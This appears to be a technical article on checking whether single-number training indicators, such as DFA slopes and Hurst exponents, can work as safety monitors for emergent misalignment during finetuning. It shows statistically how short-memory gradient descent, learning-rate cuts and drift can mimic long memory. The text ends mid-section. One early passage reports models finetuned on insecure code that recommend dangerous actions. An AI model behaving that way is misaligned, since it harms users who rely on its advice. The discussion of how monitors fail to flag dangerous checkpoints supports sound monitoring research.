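# How to validate scalar training-dynamics indicators before using them as safety monitors

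## What a single number from training can and cannot show

A scalar training-dynamics indicator is a single number computed from a neural network's training, either at one step or over a window of steps. Examples include the size of the gradient and an exponent that describes how long fluctuations persist. Some researchers propose such numbers as signs that a model is about to change abruptly, or that training is making it harmful. Judging those proposals requires some vocabulary from machine learning and more from the study of time series.

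### The numbers a training run produces

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), or some variant of it. At each step the program draws a small random sample of the training examples, the batch, and works out the gradient: the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss on that batch fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

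new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples, so with 50,000 examples and batches of 500, an epoch takes 100 steps. Because each batch is random, its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the full data. This noise is why the statistics of random processes are relevant to training.

The optimizer trajectory is the sequence of weights that the algorithm produces. It has as many dimensions as the network has weights, which means billions for a language model, so people look at summaries such as the loss, the gradient norm, the distance the weights have moved, or the average activation in some layer. Each of these has a value at every step, but an exponent can only be computed over a long stretch of steps.

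A single number tracked through training can preserve a surprising amount of information. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and compressed its whole trajectory into one scalar series. From that series they could still recover the network's maximum Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two almost identical runs drift apart. Being a single number therefore does not disqualify an indicator. But the exponent is a property of the training dynamics. How a trained model behaves towards its users is a separate question, which can't be studied with a digit classifier.

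### Why a cheap number appeals

The most direct way to find out whether training is making a model harmful is to save the model at regular intervals (each saved state is a checkpoint) and test its behaviour. This takes a lot of computation, because at each checkpoint the model must answer a set of prompts and a second language model must grade every answer. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters this way. One of its experiments used 72 prompts and 13 checkpoints per run, which comes to 936 answers and 936 gradings for a single short run. The training loss requires no extra computation, because the training program already logs it.

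They were looking for emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning (further training of an existing model) on a narrow harmful dataset. Betley and colleagues named it in 2025, after finding that models finetuned on insecure code recommended dangerous actions in conversations unrelated to code.

Training loss is a poor indicator of whether a model is becoming misaligned, because it measures how well the model fits its training data, and a good fit gives a low loss whether the data are harmful or harmless. Nghiem and colleagues called a checkpoint dangerous when more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned, and fitted a predictor of that percentage from training loss alone. On new datasets, the predictor missed 102 of 217 dangerous checkpoints, a false negative rate of 47.0%, and flagged 40 of 251 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 15.9%.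 The checkpoints came from only 36 runs, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the 95% interval for the false negative rate is wide, from 31.7% to 65.8%. Even at the low end of that interval, the predictor would miss about three in ten dangerous checkpoints, which is too many for a reliable monitor.

Researchers outside safety are also dissatisfied with loss as a measure of training. In *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, La Quang, Ugail and colleagues (2026) point out that an image classifier's accuracy can level off while its inner layers are still changing. They propose several replacements, including a memory exponent for each layer's average activation. They want to know when training has converged, but it would be easy to reuse their measures as safety monitors without noticing that this use requires different evidence.

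### The scaling claim and the prediction claim

Someone who proposes an exponent as an indicator usually makes two different claims. The scaling claim is that the series, or the distribution of its values, follows a power law over a stated range. The prediction claim is that the exponent separates harmful runs from harmless ones, or gives advance warning of a change.

The truth of a scaling claim and the usefulness of its exponent as a safety indicator do not imply each other. Suppose an analyst estimates an exponent for each of a hundred finetuning runs and gets values near 0.8 for the harmful runs and near 0.6 for the rest. If the method overstates every exponent by 0.1, the scaling claim is wrong, and there may be no power law at all, but the two groups are still as far apart as before. Now suppose instead that every run follows a power law exactly, with exponent 0.7. The scaling claim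 is then true, but the exponent cannot distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones.

Scaling claims and prediction claims also need different evidence. One sufficiently long run can provide much of the evidence for a scaling claim. A prediction claim needs many runs, including some that turned out harmful, with each run labelled by testing the model's behaviour. Similarly, *Fractal and Multifractal Time Series* (Kantelhardt, 2008) reports that exponents computed from the intervals between heartbeats reflect certain heart conditions and stages of sleep. Supporting that claim requires data from people whose heart condition or sleep stage is known, even if the scaling plot shows a straight line.

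The scaling claim matters even to someone who only wants a working monitor. A bias in the exponent does no harm if it is the same everywhere. If it grows with the learning rate or shrinks as runs get longer, the exponent may be sorting runs by their settings, in which case a monitor that did well on one laboratory's runs will fail on another's. An exponent that measures what its name suggests is more likely to work on other laboratories' runs, but it still may not.

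### Short memory and long-range dependence

The most important exponents below describe memory, which here means autocorrelation. For a series with a constant mean and variance, the autocorrelation ρ(k) is the correlation between values k steps apart. It is 1 at lag zero and, if the values are independent, 0 at every other lag.

A series has short memory when the sum of its autocorrelation ρ(k) over all lags k is finite. The standard example is the autoregressive process, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise. Its autocorrelation falls exponentially, as e^(−k/τ), where τ is a characteristic time. *Tempting long-memory* (Maraun, Rust and Timmer, 2004) measures the memory of such a process by 1 + 2Σρ(k), which is about 2τ when τ is large.

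Long-range dependence is the case in which the sum diverges. This is the usual convention in statistics, as Graves, Gramacy and colleagues (2014), in *A brief history of long memory*, explain. Typically the autocorrelation then falls as a power of the lag,

ρ(k) ∝ k^(2H−2), with H between 0.5 and 1,

where H is the Hurst exponent. With H = 0.75, for instance, correlation falls as one over the square root of the lag. No characteristic time exists: however far back one goes, the remaining correlations still add up to something infinite. H = 0.5 means no long-range dependence.

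The term "short memory" can be misleading. Take a short-memory series with τ = 100 and a long-memory series with ρ(k) = 0.5/√k. At lag 100, the short-memory series has a correlation of 0.37 and the long-memory series only 0.05. The short-memory correlations sum to about 99.5 over all lags. The long-memory correlations take about ten thousand lags to reach the same total, after which their sum keeps growing without limit. In a record of two thousand steps, the short-memory series would therefore appear to have the longer memory. The distinction depends on correlations at lags beyond any finite record, which causes most of the difficulty in testing a scaling claim.

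The exponent is named after Harold Hurst, who studied the Nile throughout his career and needed to know how large a reservoir had to be to even out its flow. He added up the yearly deviations from the mean flow, took the range of that running total and divided it by the standard deviation. For independent values, this rescaled range should grow as the square root of the number of years, which gives an exponent of 0.5. Hurst examined 690 series, from river levels to tree rings, and got exponents that averaged 0.72. Graves and colleagues regard his fitting method as highly dubious because it forced the line through a fixed point at the shortest scale, and they note that many who cite the 0.72 do not know this. The excess over 0.5 still needed explaining. Hydrologists and mathematicians considered an unusual distribution of values, a drifting mean, a record too short to show the eventual behaviour,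 and ordinary short-term correlation. It was not until the 1960s that Benoit Mandelbrot supplied a model with a constant mean and true long-range dependence, fractional Gaussian noise. Any of the rival explanations could also account for an exponent above 0.5 in a training run.

In Hurst's problem, the practical question can also differ from the theoretical one. A dam has to hold for a certain number of years. If fluctuations grow faster than the square root of time over those years, a dam designed on the assumption of independence will be too low, whether the cause is long-range dependence or a short memory with a long τ.

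### Detrended fluctuation analysis

Direct estimates of ρ(k) are unreliable at long lags, where the correlations are small relative to the noise and any drift in the mean distorts them. Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) instead estimates the exponent from the size of fluctuations around local trends. The procedure below follows PhysioNet's *Detrended Fluctuation Analysis (DFA)*, a tutorial by the method's inventors. The input is a series x(1), …, x(N).

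1. Subtract the mean of the series from every value.
2. Take the cumulative sum, so that y(k) is the total of the first k deviations. This is the profile. One can picture it as the position of a walker whose steps are the deviations.
3. Cut the profile into windows of equal length n.
4. In each window, fit a straight line by least squares and subtract it.
5. Compute the root-mean-square residual over all the windows: F(n) = √[(1/N) Σ (y(k) − trend(k))²].
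6. Repeat for many values of n, plot log F(n) against log n, and fit a straight line. Its slope, α, is the result.

The slope carries information about memory because of how far a walker gets. Kantelhardt, Koscielny-Bunde and colleagues, in *Detecting Long-range Correlations with Detrended Fluctuation Analysis*, start from the mean-square displacement of the profile after n steps, which is

n·C(0) + 2 Σ (n − k)·C(k), summed over k from 1 to n − 1,

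where C(k) is the autocovariance, that is, ρ(k) times the variance. If the values are independent, only the first term remains. The squared displacement grows as n, the displacement itself as √n, and the slope is 0.5. Short memory makes the displacement larger but does not alter this growth in long windows, because the sum of C(k) is finite. If C(k) falls as k^(2H−2), the second term grows as n^(2H) and takes over, and the slope becomes H.

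A slope of 0.5 means that the series has no correlation or only short memory. Slopes below 0.5 indicate that high values tend to be followed by low ones, while slopes between 0.5 and 1 suggest long-range dependence. A slope of 1.0 corresponds to pink (1/f) noise, whose power is inversely proportional to frequency, and marks the border between series with a stable mean and series that wander. A random walk, which is a running total of independent steps, has a slope of 1.5.

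A slope above 1 does not necessarily indicate more memory than a slope below 1. For slopes between 1 and 2, *Detrended Fluctuation Analysis* (Hardstone, Poil and colleagues, 2012) subtracts one to get the Hurst exponent, H. A slope of 1.5 therefore means H = 0.5, with no long-range dependence in the steps between successive values. A neural network weight is a running total of its updates, so the same run can give a slope of 1.5 for the weight and 0.5 for its updates. A reported slope of 1.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which series was analysed.

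Despite the word "detrended" in its name, basic linear DFA removes only a constant level from each window of the original series, with a different level for each window. This is because a straight line in the profile corresponds to a constant level in the original series. A loss that falls steadily through training is a sloping line in the original series and a curve in the profile, so removing that trend requires quadratic fits. This variant, called DFA2, handles only trends in the original series that are close to straight within each window.

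The reliability of the slope also depends on the amount of data. Kantelhardt reports standard errors of about 0.1 for 500 points, 0.05 for 3,000 and 0.03 for 10,000, and concludes that a slope of 0.6 from 500 points is not significant. The choice of window sizes adds to the uncertainty. Very small windows push the slope upwards, and very large ones leave too few windows to average. Kantelhardt limits windows to a quarter of the record, and Maraun and colleagues limit them to about a tenth. Enough data is usually hard to get from an indicator recorded once per epoch, but one recorded at every training step can provide it.

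### Why a straight line is not enough

Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) returns a slope for any series, and a line fitted to points on a log-log plot nearly always looks like a good fit. Maraun and colleagues showed how this can mislead, using two artificial series of 70,492 points each, equivalent to 193 years of daily temperatures. One was fractional Gaussian noise with a true exponent of 0.6. The other had only short memory, because it was the sum of three autoregressive processes with characteristic times of 3 days, 21 days and about a year and a half. In windows longer than roughly 300 days, the slope of the second series followed that of the first, so DFA could not tell them apart at those scales even with that much data.

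They draw the conclusion that an inference of long-range dependence has two parts: the data must be compatible with it, and the analyst must rule out the other correlation structures that could have produced the same plot. A good fit addresses only the first part. Three checks address the second:

- **Surrogate data** are artificial series that keep chosen properties of the real one and destroy the property under test, as when an analyst shuffles the values and sees whether the exponent drops to 0.5.
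- **Crossover detection** looks for a time scale at which the slope of the log-log plot changes, since a slope that settles at 0.5 in long windows points to short memory.
- **Comparison with non-scaling alternatives** asks whether a model without a power law, such as a short-memory process or a lognormal distribution, fits the same data equally well.

All three need only the series itself, without a label for whether the run turned out harmful. They therefore provide at most indirect evidence about the prediction claim, by identifying the run lengths, learning rates and drifts that can change an exponent without changing the model's behaviour.

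## Ordinary gradient descent that looks like long memory

Near a minimum of the loss, stochastic gradient descent is simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution has only short memory. Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) of 10,000 steps can still return a slope of 1.0, the value for 1/f noise. Because the correct answer is known from the algebra, this example is a good test of checks meant to catch short memory being mistaken for long memory.

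### One direction of a quadratic loss

Close to a minimum, almost any smooth loss is approximately quadratic. For a single weight w, measured from the minimum, the loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature: large in a steep valley, small in a flat one. The gradient is hw, and the random choice of batch adds noise ξ. The update rule becomes

w(t+1) = w(t) − η[h·w(t) + ξ(t)] = (1 − ηh)·w(t) − η·ξ(t)

If the noise at different steps is independent, this is an autoregressive process. Its autocorrelation at lag k is (1 − ηh)^k, which is close to e^(−k/τ) with τ ≈ 1/(ηh). With η = 0.01 and h = 1, each step keeps 99% of the weight's displacement, and τ is about 100 steps. The weight's variance settles at about ησ²/(2h), where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise.

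In windows much shorter than τ, the pull towards the minimum has little time to act, so the weight moves like a random walk and the DFA slope is near 1.5. In windows much longer than τ, the weight has forgotten its starting point many times over, and the slope is near 0.5. Höll, Kiyono and Kantz (2018), in *Theoretical foundation of detrending methods for fluctuation analysis*, warn that autoregressive processes reach their final slope only in long windows. If s² is the variance of the weight, the two limits here are

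F²(n) ≈ s²n³/(210τ) for n much smaller than τ

F²(n) ≈ 2s²τn/15 for n much larger than τ

The two expressions are equal at n = √28·τ, so the plot bends at about 5.3 times the correlation time, or about 530 steps in this example. The bend is gradual, with a local slope of 1.37 in windows of 100 steps, 1.02 at 500, 0.83 at 1,000 and still 0.57 at 5,000.

Suppose an analyst has a record of 10,000 steps and uses windows of 100 to 2,500 steps, so the longest is a quarter of the record. This range includes the bend. A single line fitted to the expected values has a slope of 1.02 and an R² (the share of the variation in log F that the line accounts for) of about 0.99. The analyst would report 1/f structure even though the process has a memory of only 100 steps.

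A high R² doesn't show that a series has long memory, yet some analysts choose their fitting windows by requiring a minimum R². Grech and Mazur (2012), in *On the scaling ranges of detrended fluctuation analysis*, found that the width of the range this rule allows changes linearly with both the record length and the required R². They studied uncorrelated and long-memory series, for which a straight line is the right model, but meeting the minimum R² doesn't establish that a line is the right model for other series.

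*Detrended Fluctuation Analysis of Autoregressive Processes* (Morariu, Buimaga-Iarinca and colleagues, 2007) reports the same effect in simulated autoregressive series of 1,000 values. With a coefficient of 0.7, which means a correlation time of 2.8 steps, the slope was 0.97 in windows of about 4 to 25 steps. In longer windows the slope was close to 0.5 for most series, but it stayed above 0.6 for coefficients above 0.8. A coefficient of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation time of 4.5 steps, so even a record more than 200 times as long as the correlation time can be too short to give a slope close to 0.5.

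### A sum over many curvatures

The eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are directions along which a quadratic loss splits into separate one-dimensional problems. Each problem has its own curvature, given by the eigenvalue, and therefore its own correlation time. An indicator that is a linear combination of the network's weights mixes all of these correlation times.

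The easiest way to add them up is through the spectrum, which describes how the variance of a series divides among frequencies. For one direction, at a low angular frequency ω, it is, up to a constant factor,

S(ω; h) = σ²(h) / [h² + (ω/η)²]

This is flat below ω = ηh and falls as 1/ω² above it. Now let g(h) be the number of directions per unit of curvature, and suppose that the product g(h)·σ²(h) equals a constant A between a smallest curvature h₁ and a largest h₂. If the noise in different directions is independent, the spectra add:

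S(ω) = A ∫ dh / [h² + (ω/η)²] = (Aη/ω)·[arctan(ηh₂/ω) − arctan(ηh₁/ω)]

For frequencies well between ηh₁ and ηh₂, the first arctangent is close to π/2 and the second is close to zero, which leaves πAη/(2ω), a 1/f spectrum. It arises because a direction of curvature h has variance ησ²/(2h), so when the product is constant, every decade of correlation times contributes equally to the total variance.

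With η = 0.01 and curvatures from 0.001 to 10, the correlation times range from 10 to 100,000 steps. The autocorrelation of the sum is 0.69 at lag 100, 0.44 at lag 1,000, 0.20 at lag 10,000 and 0.02 at lag 100,000, after which it decays exponentially. Its total over all lags is finite, about 11,000, so the sum has short memory.

DFA can't reveal the upper crossover, which lies near 500,000 steps, in a record of ordinary length. *Effect of Trends on Detrended Fluctuation Analysis* (Hu, Ivanov and colleagues, 2001) proved that the squared fluctuation functions of independent series add, so the slope for their sum is easy to compute. It is 1.02 in windows of 1,000 steps, 0.99 at 10,000, 0.92 at 100,000 and 0.65 at a million. If windows may cover at most a tenth of the record, the analyst needs 5 million steps to reach the crossover, and a 10,000-step record contains no trace of it.

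The spectrum of this process is close to 1/f for correlation times from 10 to 100,000 steps, but the weights do not have long-range dependence. A 10,000-step record fits a claim of long-range dependence as well as it fits the claim about the spectrum. An analyst could defend only the claim about the spectrum, and only for the part of the range that the record covers.

If the product g(h)·σ²(h) varies as h^b, with b between −1 and 1, the same integral gives a spectrum proportional to 1/ω^(1−b) and a DFA slope of 1 − b/2. The slope then measures how curvature and noise are distributed across directions, which is not what the exponent's name suggests. Two runs can have different slopes because one network has more flat directions, even if the same memoryless noise drives both.

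Sums of this kind can produce true long memory in one limiting case. Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, describe Clive Granger's 1980 result that a sum of very many autoregressive series has long memory if their coefficients follow a beta distribution, which extends to 1. For gradient descent, this would require curvatures arbitrarily close to zero. A finite network has finitely many directions, so it has a smallest positive curvature, and the crossover exists even if nobody could train long enough to see it.

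A few short-memory components can produce a convincing scaling range. Maraun and colleagues built a short-memory series from three autoregressive processes, and its slope stayed near 0.6 in windows from about 600 to 6,000 steps. The slope settled at 0.5 only when they simulated a million values, fourteen times the length of their original record.

### Momentum and shuffled batches

Most training differs from this model in two ways. One is momentum: the optimizer keeps a velocity, multiplies it by a factor β at every step, subtracts η times the new gradient, and moves the weights by the result. With β = 0.9, the velocity has a memory of about 10 steps. Each weight now depends on its last two values. In the form used by Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the rule is

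w(t+1) = (1 + β − ηh)·w(t) − β·w(t−1) − η·ξ(t)

With momentum, the weight follows a second-order autoregressive process, which still has short memory but puts the bends in different places. In a flat direction, the correlation time becomes about (1 − β)/(ηh). At β = 0.9 this is a tenth of its value without momentum, so the longest correlation time in the sum above drops from 100,000 steps to 10,000. In the direction with h = 1, the weight overshoots the minimum and oscillates with a period of about 70 steps, decaying over about 19 steps. In windows of fewer than 10 steps the path is smooth, which pushes the slope above 1.5 and adds another bend. Morariu and colleagues also simulated second-order processes and found that the slope changed continuously with window size when the second coefficient was strongly negative, around −0.7 to −0.8. Momentum of 0.9 makes that coefficient −0.9.

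The other difference is that the noise is not independent. Training programs usually shuffle the examples and use each one exactly once per epoch, which statisticians call sampling without replacement. Suppose that an epoch has B batches of equal size and that the weights stay fixed. The B gradients then average exactly to the full gradient, so their noise terms sum to zero. If each term has variance σ² and any two have correlation c, the variance of the sum is Bσ² + B(B − 1)cσ². Setting this to zero gives

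c = −1/(B − 1)

With B = 1,000 batches per epoch, the noise in two batches from the same epoch has a correlation of about −0.001. Two batches k steps apart may fall in different epochs, and their noise is then uncorrelated. Averaging over both cases, Kühn and Rosenow obtain a correlation of −(B − k)/[B(B − 1)] for lags up to B, and zero for longer lags.

A correlation of −0.001 is too small to detect in one series of 20,000 steps, where the standard error of an estimated autocorrelation is about 0.007. Kühn and Rosenow had to average over 5,000 directions to see it. But the correlations over all lags add up to −½, so the memory measure 1 + 2Σρ(k) is 0, whereas it would be 1 for independent noise. The running total of the noise returns to zero at the end of every epoch. DFA of this noise gives a slope of 0.5 in windows much shorter than an epoch, and the slope falls towards 0 in windows much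 longer than one.

The effect on the weights is large in flat directions. Kühn and Rosenow solved the quadratic model with momentum and shuffled batches, and found a crossover at a curvature of 3(1 − β)/(ηB). Above the crossover, the formulas for independent noise still hold, and if the noise variance is proportional to curvature, the weights fluctuate equally in all these directions. Below it, the variance of the weights is proportional to curvature, so the weights fluctuate far less in the flattest directions than they would with independent noise.

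They explain this through a time scale, defined as twice the variance of the weight divided by the variance of its velocity. This time scale equals the correlation time of the velocity. With momentum, it differs from the time over which the weight's position stays correlated. If the noise were independent, the time scale would be about (1 + β)/(ηh), which grows without limit as the curvature h shrinks. Shuffling caps it at (B/3)·(1 + β)/(1 − β).

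To test the theory, they trained LeNet, a small image classifier with about 137,000 parameters, for 100 epochs of 1,000 batches with momentum 0.9. They held the learning rate at 0.0007 for 20 more epochs and recorded the weights along the 5,000 directions of highest curvature. For these settings, the theory caps the time scales at 6,333 steps, a little over six epochs. Below the crossover curvature, weight variance grew as curvature to the power 1.077 (± 0.012), close to the predicted 1, and the measured time scales agreed reasonably well with the theory. When they drew batches with replacement, the anti-correlation vanished and the longest time scale grew about tenfold, to a limit set by the length of the record. A larger network, ResNet-20, gave an exponent of 0.820 (± 0.099) over its 400 directions of highest curvature. The theory assumes that the weights hardly move within an epoch, which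 is plausible late in training but much less plausible early on.

Shuffling also limits the range of periods over which the sum follows 1/f. It multiplies the spectrum by 1 − [sin(ωB/2)/(ωB/2)]², which is close to 1 at periods much shorter than an epoch and close to 0 at much longer ones. In the example without momentum and with B = 1,000, the spectrum rises as 1/f only up to a period of about one and a half epochs, then falls. A 10,000-step record would include this crossover because it covers ten epochs. So the same network trained on the same data could pass or fail a test for 1/f structure depending on how the training program draws its batches.

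Experiments have to determine whether the product of noise and density is roughly constant in a real network. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, found that noise variance grows as a power of curvature and derived that the exponent lies between 1 and 2. In their experiments, the exponent was about 1 for mean squared error and clearly above 1 for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. The product can therefore be constant only if the density of curvatures h falls off at a rate between 1/h and 1/h².

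Kühn and Rosenow's LeNet had 35 directions with curvature h above 0.43 and 5,000 above about 0.005, which implies that the density of directions fell roughly as 1/h². The noise grew almost in proportion to h, so the product of density and noise fell roughly as 1/h. With independent noise, the flattest directions would then dominate the sum, and its spectrum would be closer to 1/f² than to 1/f. If the noise instead grew roughly as h², the spectrum would be close to 1/f. Ordinary training can therefore produce a 1/f spectrum, but only if the noise and curvature match in a particular way.

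The choice of coordinates can also produce a misleading exponent. In 2021, Feng and Tu reported a power law between the curvature of the loss and the variance of the weights. They analysed the weights along their principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance in the recorded weights. Kühn and Rosenow simulated 12,000 steps of descent in 2,500 directions with identical curvature and noise. The principal components of that record had very different variances and correlation times, although the true values were the same in every direction. On the first layer of LeNet, the exponent was 1.54 along principal components and 1.02 along Hessian eigenvectors.

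### Finding the bend

Crossover detection estimates a slope at each window size instead of one slope for the whole plot. Maraun and colleagues computed F(n) at about 50 window sizes per factor of ten and fitted a short line to 21 neighbouring points at a time. Fitting fewer points makes the local slopes noisy, and fitting more blurs the bend. A single line through the whole plot blurs the bend most, so it can't show whether the slope was constant.

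Local slopes vary by chance even when the true slope is constant, and neighbouring slopes share data, so textbook error bars do not apply. Maraun and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 series from each candidate model, each as long as the real record, and found the band that held 95% of the local slopes at each window size. An observed curve that leaves the band of a long-memory model is evidence against that model. This method did not settle whether daily temperatures in Prague from 1800 to 1992 have long memory. In long windows the record fitted the bands of both the short-memory and long-memory models, though the short-memory model did better over all windows together.

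Another way to look for a bend is to compare the fit of one line with that of two lines that meet at a breakpoint. The two-line fit has an extra slope and a free breakpoint, so it always leaves smaller residuals, even for a series with perfect scaling. Standard tests for the improvement assume independent points, but the points of F(n) are not independent. The analyst can instead simulate series from the best single-exponent model, apply both fits to each, and check whether the improvement in the real record exceeds the improvement in nearly all the simulated series.

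A linear trend can bend the DFA curve at a scale where the memory of the process does not change. Hu and colleagues showed that a linear trend alone has a DFA slope of 2. When they added one to noise of slope α, the noise dominated short windows and the trend dominated long ones. The crossover scaled as A^(−1/(2−α)), where A is the steepness of the trend, and did not depend on the record length. For uncorrelated noise the predicted exponent is −0.67, and their simulations gave −0.65. Even a mild drift of three standard deviations over 10,000 steps puts the crossover at about 810 steps.

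Switching to a related method does not necessarily help. *Comparison of detrending methods for fluctuation analysis* (2008) reports false crossovers at 187, 186 and 170 steps for standard DFA and two alternatives, respectively, in a test with a drift of ten standard deviations. A difference between linear and quadratic DFA in long windows is a sign of drift. Network weights do drift during training. Kühn and Rosenow found that LeNet's weights were still moving at a nearly constant velocity after the loss had levelled off, and they subtracted that motion before measuring anything else.

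Hu and colleagues found that a sine-wave trend has a slope of 2 in windows shorter than its period and 0 in longer ones, and that adding it to noise can create three crossovers. A cyclical learning rate could have this effect on the loss.

The table compares five kinds of series under linear DFA, for a record of 10,000 steps. The slopes are expected values, before sampling error.

| Series | Slope at 100 steps | At 500 | At 2,500 | One line, 100 to 2,500 |
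|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 1/f noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One direction, τ = 100 | 1.37 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| Sum of directions, τ from 10 to 100,000 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Uncorrelated noise plus a drift of 3 standard deviations | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.95 | 0.97 |
| Uncorrelated noise plus one jump of 1 standard deviation, at a random time | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 0.98 |

Fitting a single line gives nearly the same result for all five cases. Local slopes distinguish three of them from true long memory, because the slope falls steadily for the single direction and rises for drift and jumps. Combinations are harder to detect because drift can raise the slope in long windows, where short memory would lower it. Local slopes also fail to rule out the sum of directions, because its slope is slightly high only in short windows, where analysts expect some distortion anyway.

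### Comparing short-memory and long-memory models

A likelihood comparison uses the whole record, whereas DFA reduces it to a few dozen values of F(n). The analyst writes down a model, calculates the probability of the observed series under that model, and adjusts the parameters to maximize that probability.

The usual short-memory family is ARMA(p, q), in which each value depends on the previous p values and the previous q noise terms. ARFIMA(p, d, q) adds one parameter, d, for long memory. In the simplest case, with p = q = 0, the model is

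x(t) = d·x(t−1) + [d(1 − d)/2]·x(t−2) + … + noise

The coefficients shrink as a power of the lag and never reach zero. For d = 0.25, the first three are 0.25, 0.094 and 0.055. The Hurst exponent is H = d + ½. Setting d = 0 turns ARFIMA back into ARMA, so testing for long memory means checking whether a nonzero d improves the fit enough to justify an extra parameter.

Information criteria penalize that parameter. Akaike's criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L the maximized likelihood. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k ln N for a record of N values. Both favor the model with the lower score. At N = 10,000, an extra parameter adds 2 points to the penalty under AIC and 9.2 under BIC.

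Both families need the same choice of short-memory terms. If an analyst fits ARFIMA(0, d, 0) to a weight with a correlation time of 100 steps, d is the only parameter that can account for the correlation, so its estimate will be large. ARFIMA(1, d, 0) has an autoregressive coefficient that can account for it instead, and with 10,000 steps, or a hundred correlation times, the estimate of d should be close to zero. With momentum, the autoregressive order p has to be at least 2. A 1/f series corresponds to d = 0.5, where ARFIMA stops being stationary, so the analyst has to difference the series first or use a version of the method that allows larger d.

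This comparison can also fail when the series is a sum over many curvatures. The sum of three first-order autoregressive processes is an ARMA(3, 2) model with six parameters, counting the noise variance, while ARFIMA(0, d, 0) has two. The four extra parameters add a penalty of 8 points under AIC and 37 under BIC. Unless the true model's better fit outweighs that penalty, the criterion selects long memory for a series that has none. A wider range of correlation times requires more components, which increases the penalty further.

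Maraun and colleagues recommend an Akaike-type criterion for choosing between short-memory and long-memory models. They note that some short-memory model will always fit a finite record, but it needs more parameters and tuning as the scaling range grows, so a long-memory model can be the more economical description. If the criterion favors ARFIMA, the result supports a power law over the recorded range but not necessarily at longer lags.

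### Learning-rate cuts as regime switches

ARMA and ARFIMA both assume that the statistics of a series stay the same over time. If the mean jumps a few times, both models are wrong, but ARFIMA, the one with long memory, often fits better. *Long Memory and Regime Switching* (Diebold and Inoue, 2001) shows that a series that switches between regimes is easy to mistake for one with long memory when the switches are rare.

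The argument rests on how fast the variance of a running total grows with the record length T. Under long memory it grows as T^(2d+1). The model series is noise added to a mean that changes with a small probability p at each step, and p shrinks as the record gets longer. If p falls as T^(2d−2), the variance of the total grows at the long-memory rate. When p is proportional to 1/T, every record contains about the same number of jumps, and the series resembles one with d = 0.5. The shrinking probability is a thought experiment, meant to describe records that happen to contain only a few jumps.

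Diebold and Inoue then simulated models with fixed probabilities, including one that switched between means of 0 and 1 with independent noise added. This process has short memory for any fixed switching probability, so a test of d = 0 at the 5% level should reject about 5% of the time. With a 0.1% chance of switching at each step, the test rejected in 20% of records of 100 values, 63% of records of 1,000 and 96% of records of 3,500, which contain between three and four switches on average. With a 5% chance of switching, the rejection rate peaked at 49% and fell to 17% by 4,000 values. When switches were rare, more data therefore made false rejections more frequent, at least up to the lengths they simulated.

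Many training schedules cut the learning rate η sharply two or three times, which is the kind of rare switching that produces apparent long memory. In the quadratic model, noise keeps the average loss above its minimum by ησ²/4 per direction. A tenfold cut in η lowers this excess tenfold, so the loss series jumps to a new mean. The cut also makes the correlation time 1/(ηh) ten times longer. For the direction with h = 1, the local DFA slope in windows of 500 steps rises from 1.02 to 1.43, although neither the loss surface nor the noise has changed.

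The configuration file records when the learning rate was cut, so an analyst can split the record at each cut, discard the stretch in which the weights settle to the new rate, and estimate the exponent separately in each segment. If the exponent of the whole record is well above those of its segments, the schedule is the likely cause. The segment estimates are less precise because each segment is shorter than the whole record. A smooth schedule has no cuts, so the analyst has to choose a stretch in which the rate hardly changes, or hold the rate constant as Kühn and Rosenow did. Other changes of regime, such as a new mixture of training data or a restart after a crash, need the same treatment.

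Unmodelled switches do not explain every case of apparent long memory. Ashley and Patterson (2010) list several papers that attribute it to structural shifts or nonlinear dependence, but they also cite 2005 work by Baillie and Kapetanios, who still found long memory in a number of series after modelling nonlinear dependence. Diebold and Inoue themselves advise against calling long memory "spurious" whenever a switching model would do, since a long-memory model may still forecast well. That argument works for forecasting a single series, but it is much weaker for comparing exponents across training runs with different numbers of learning-rate cuts.

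## The Hurst exponent of gradient noise and the choice of surrogate data

In the quadratic model, long correlations in the weights come from flat directions of the loss, while the noise that drives the weights has no long memory. In *Understanding Long Range Memory Effects in Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Zhang and Liu (2021) proposed instead that the gradient noise itself has long-range dependence. They estimated its Hurst exponent, H, in a range of networks and found values that differ from the value for independent noise. Whether this difference is evidence of long memory depends on which series they analysed and what they compared it with.

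### Gradient noise as fractional Brownian motion

Gradient noise is the gradient on one batch minus the gradient on the full data, both at the same weights. Theorists usually treat it as independent from step to step, with either a Gaussian or a heavy-tailed distribution. Tan and colleagues rejected both versions. They modelled the noise as the increments of fractional Brownian motion, a Gaussian random path B(t) with mean zero and covariance

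E[B(t)B(s)] = ½(t^(2H) + s^(2H) − |t − s|^(2H))

The increments of this path are Mandelbrot's fractional Gaussian noise. At H = 0.5 they are independent and the path is ordinary Brownian motion.

Tan and colleagues call a Hurst exponent below 0.5, where a fall tends to follow a rise, "short-range dependence", which is not what short memory means in statistics. *On the Theoretical Properties of Noise Correlation in Stochastic Optimization* (2022) uses the clearer term "anticorrelated". The wording matters because Tan and colleagues report long-range memory effects in their abstract but describe the demonstrated effect as short-range in their conclusion.

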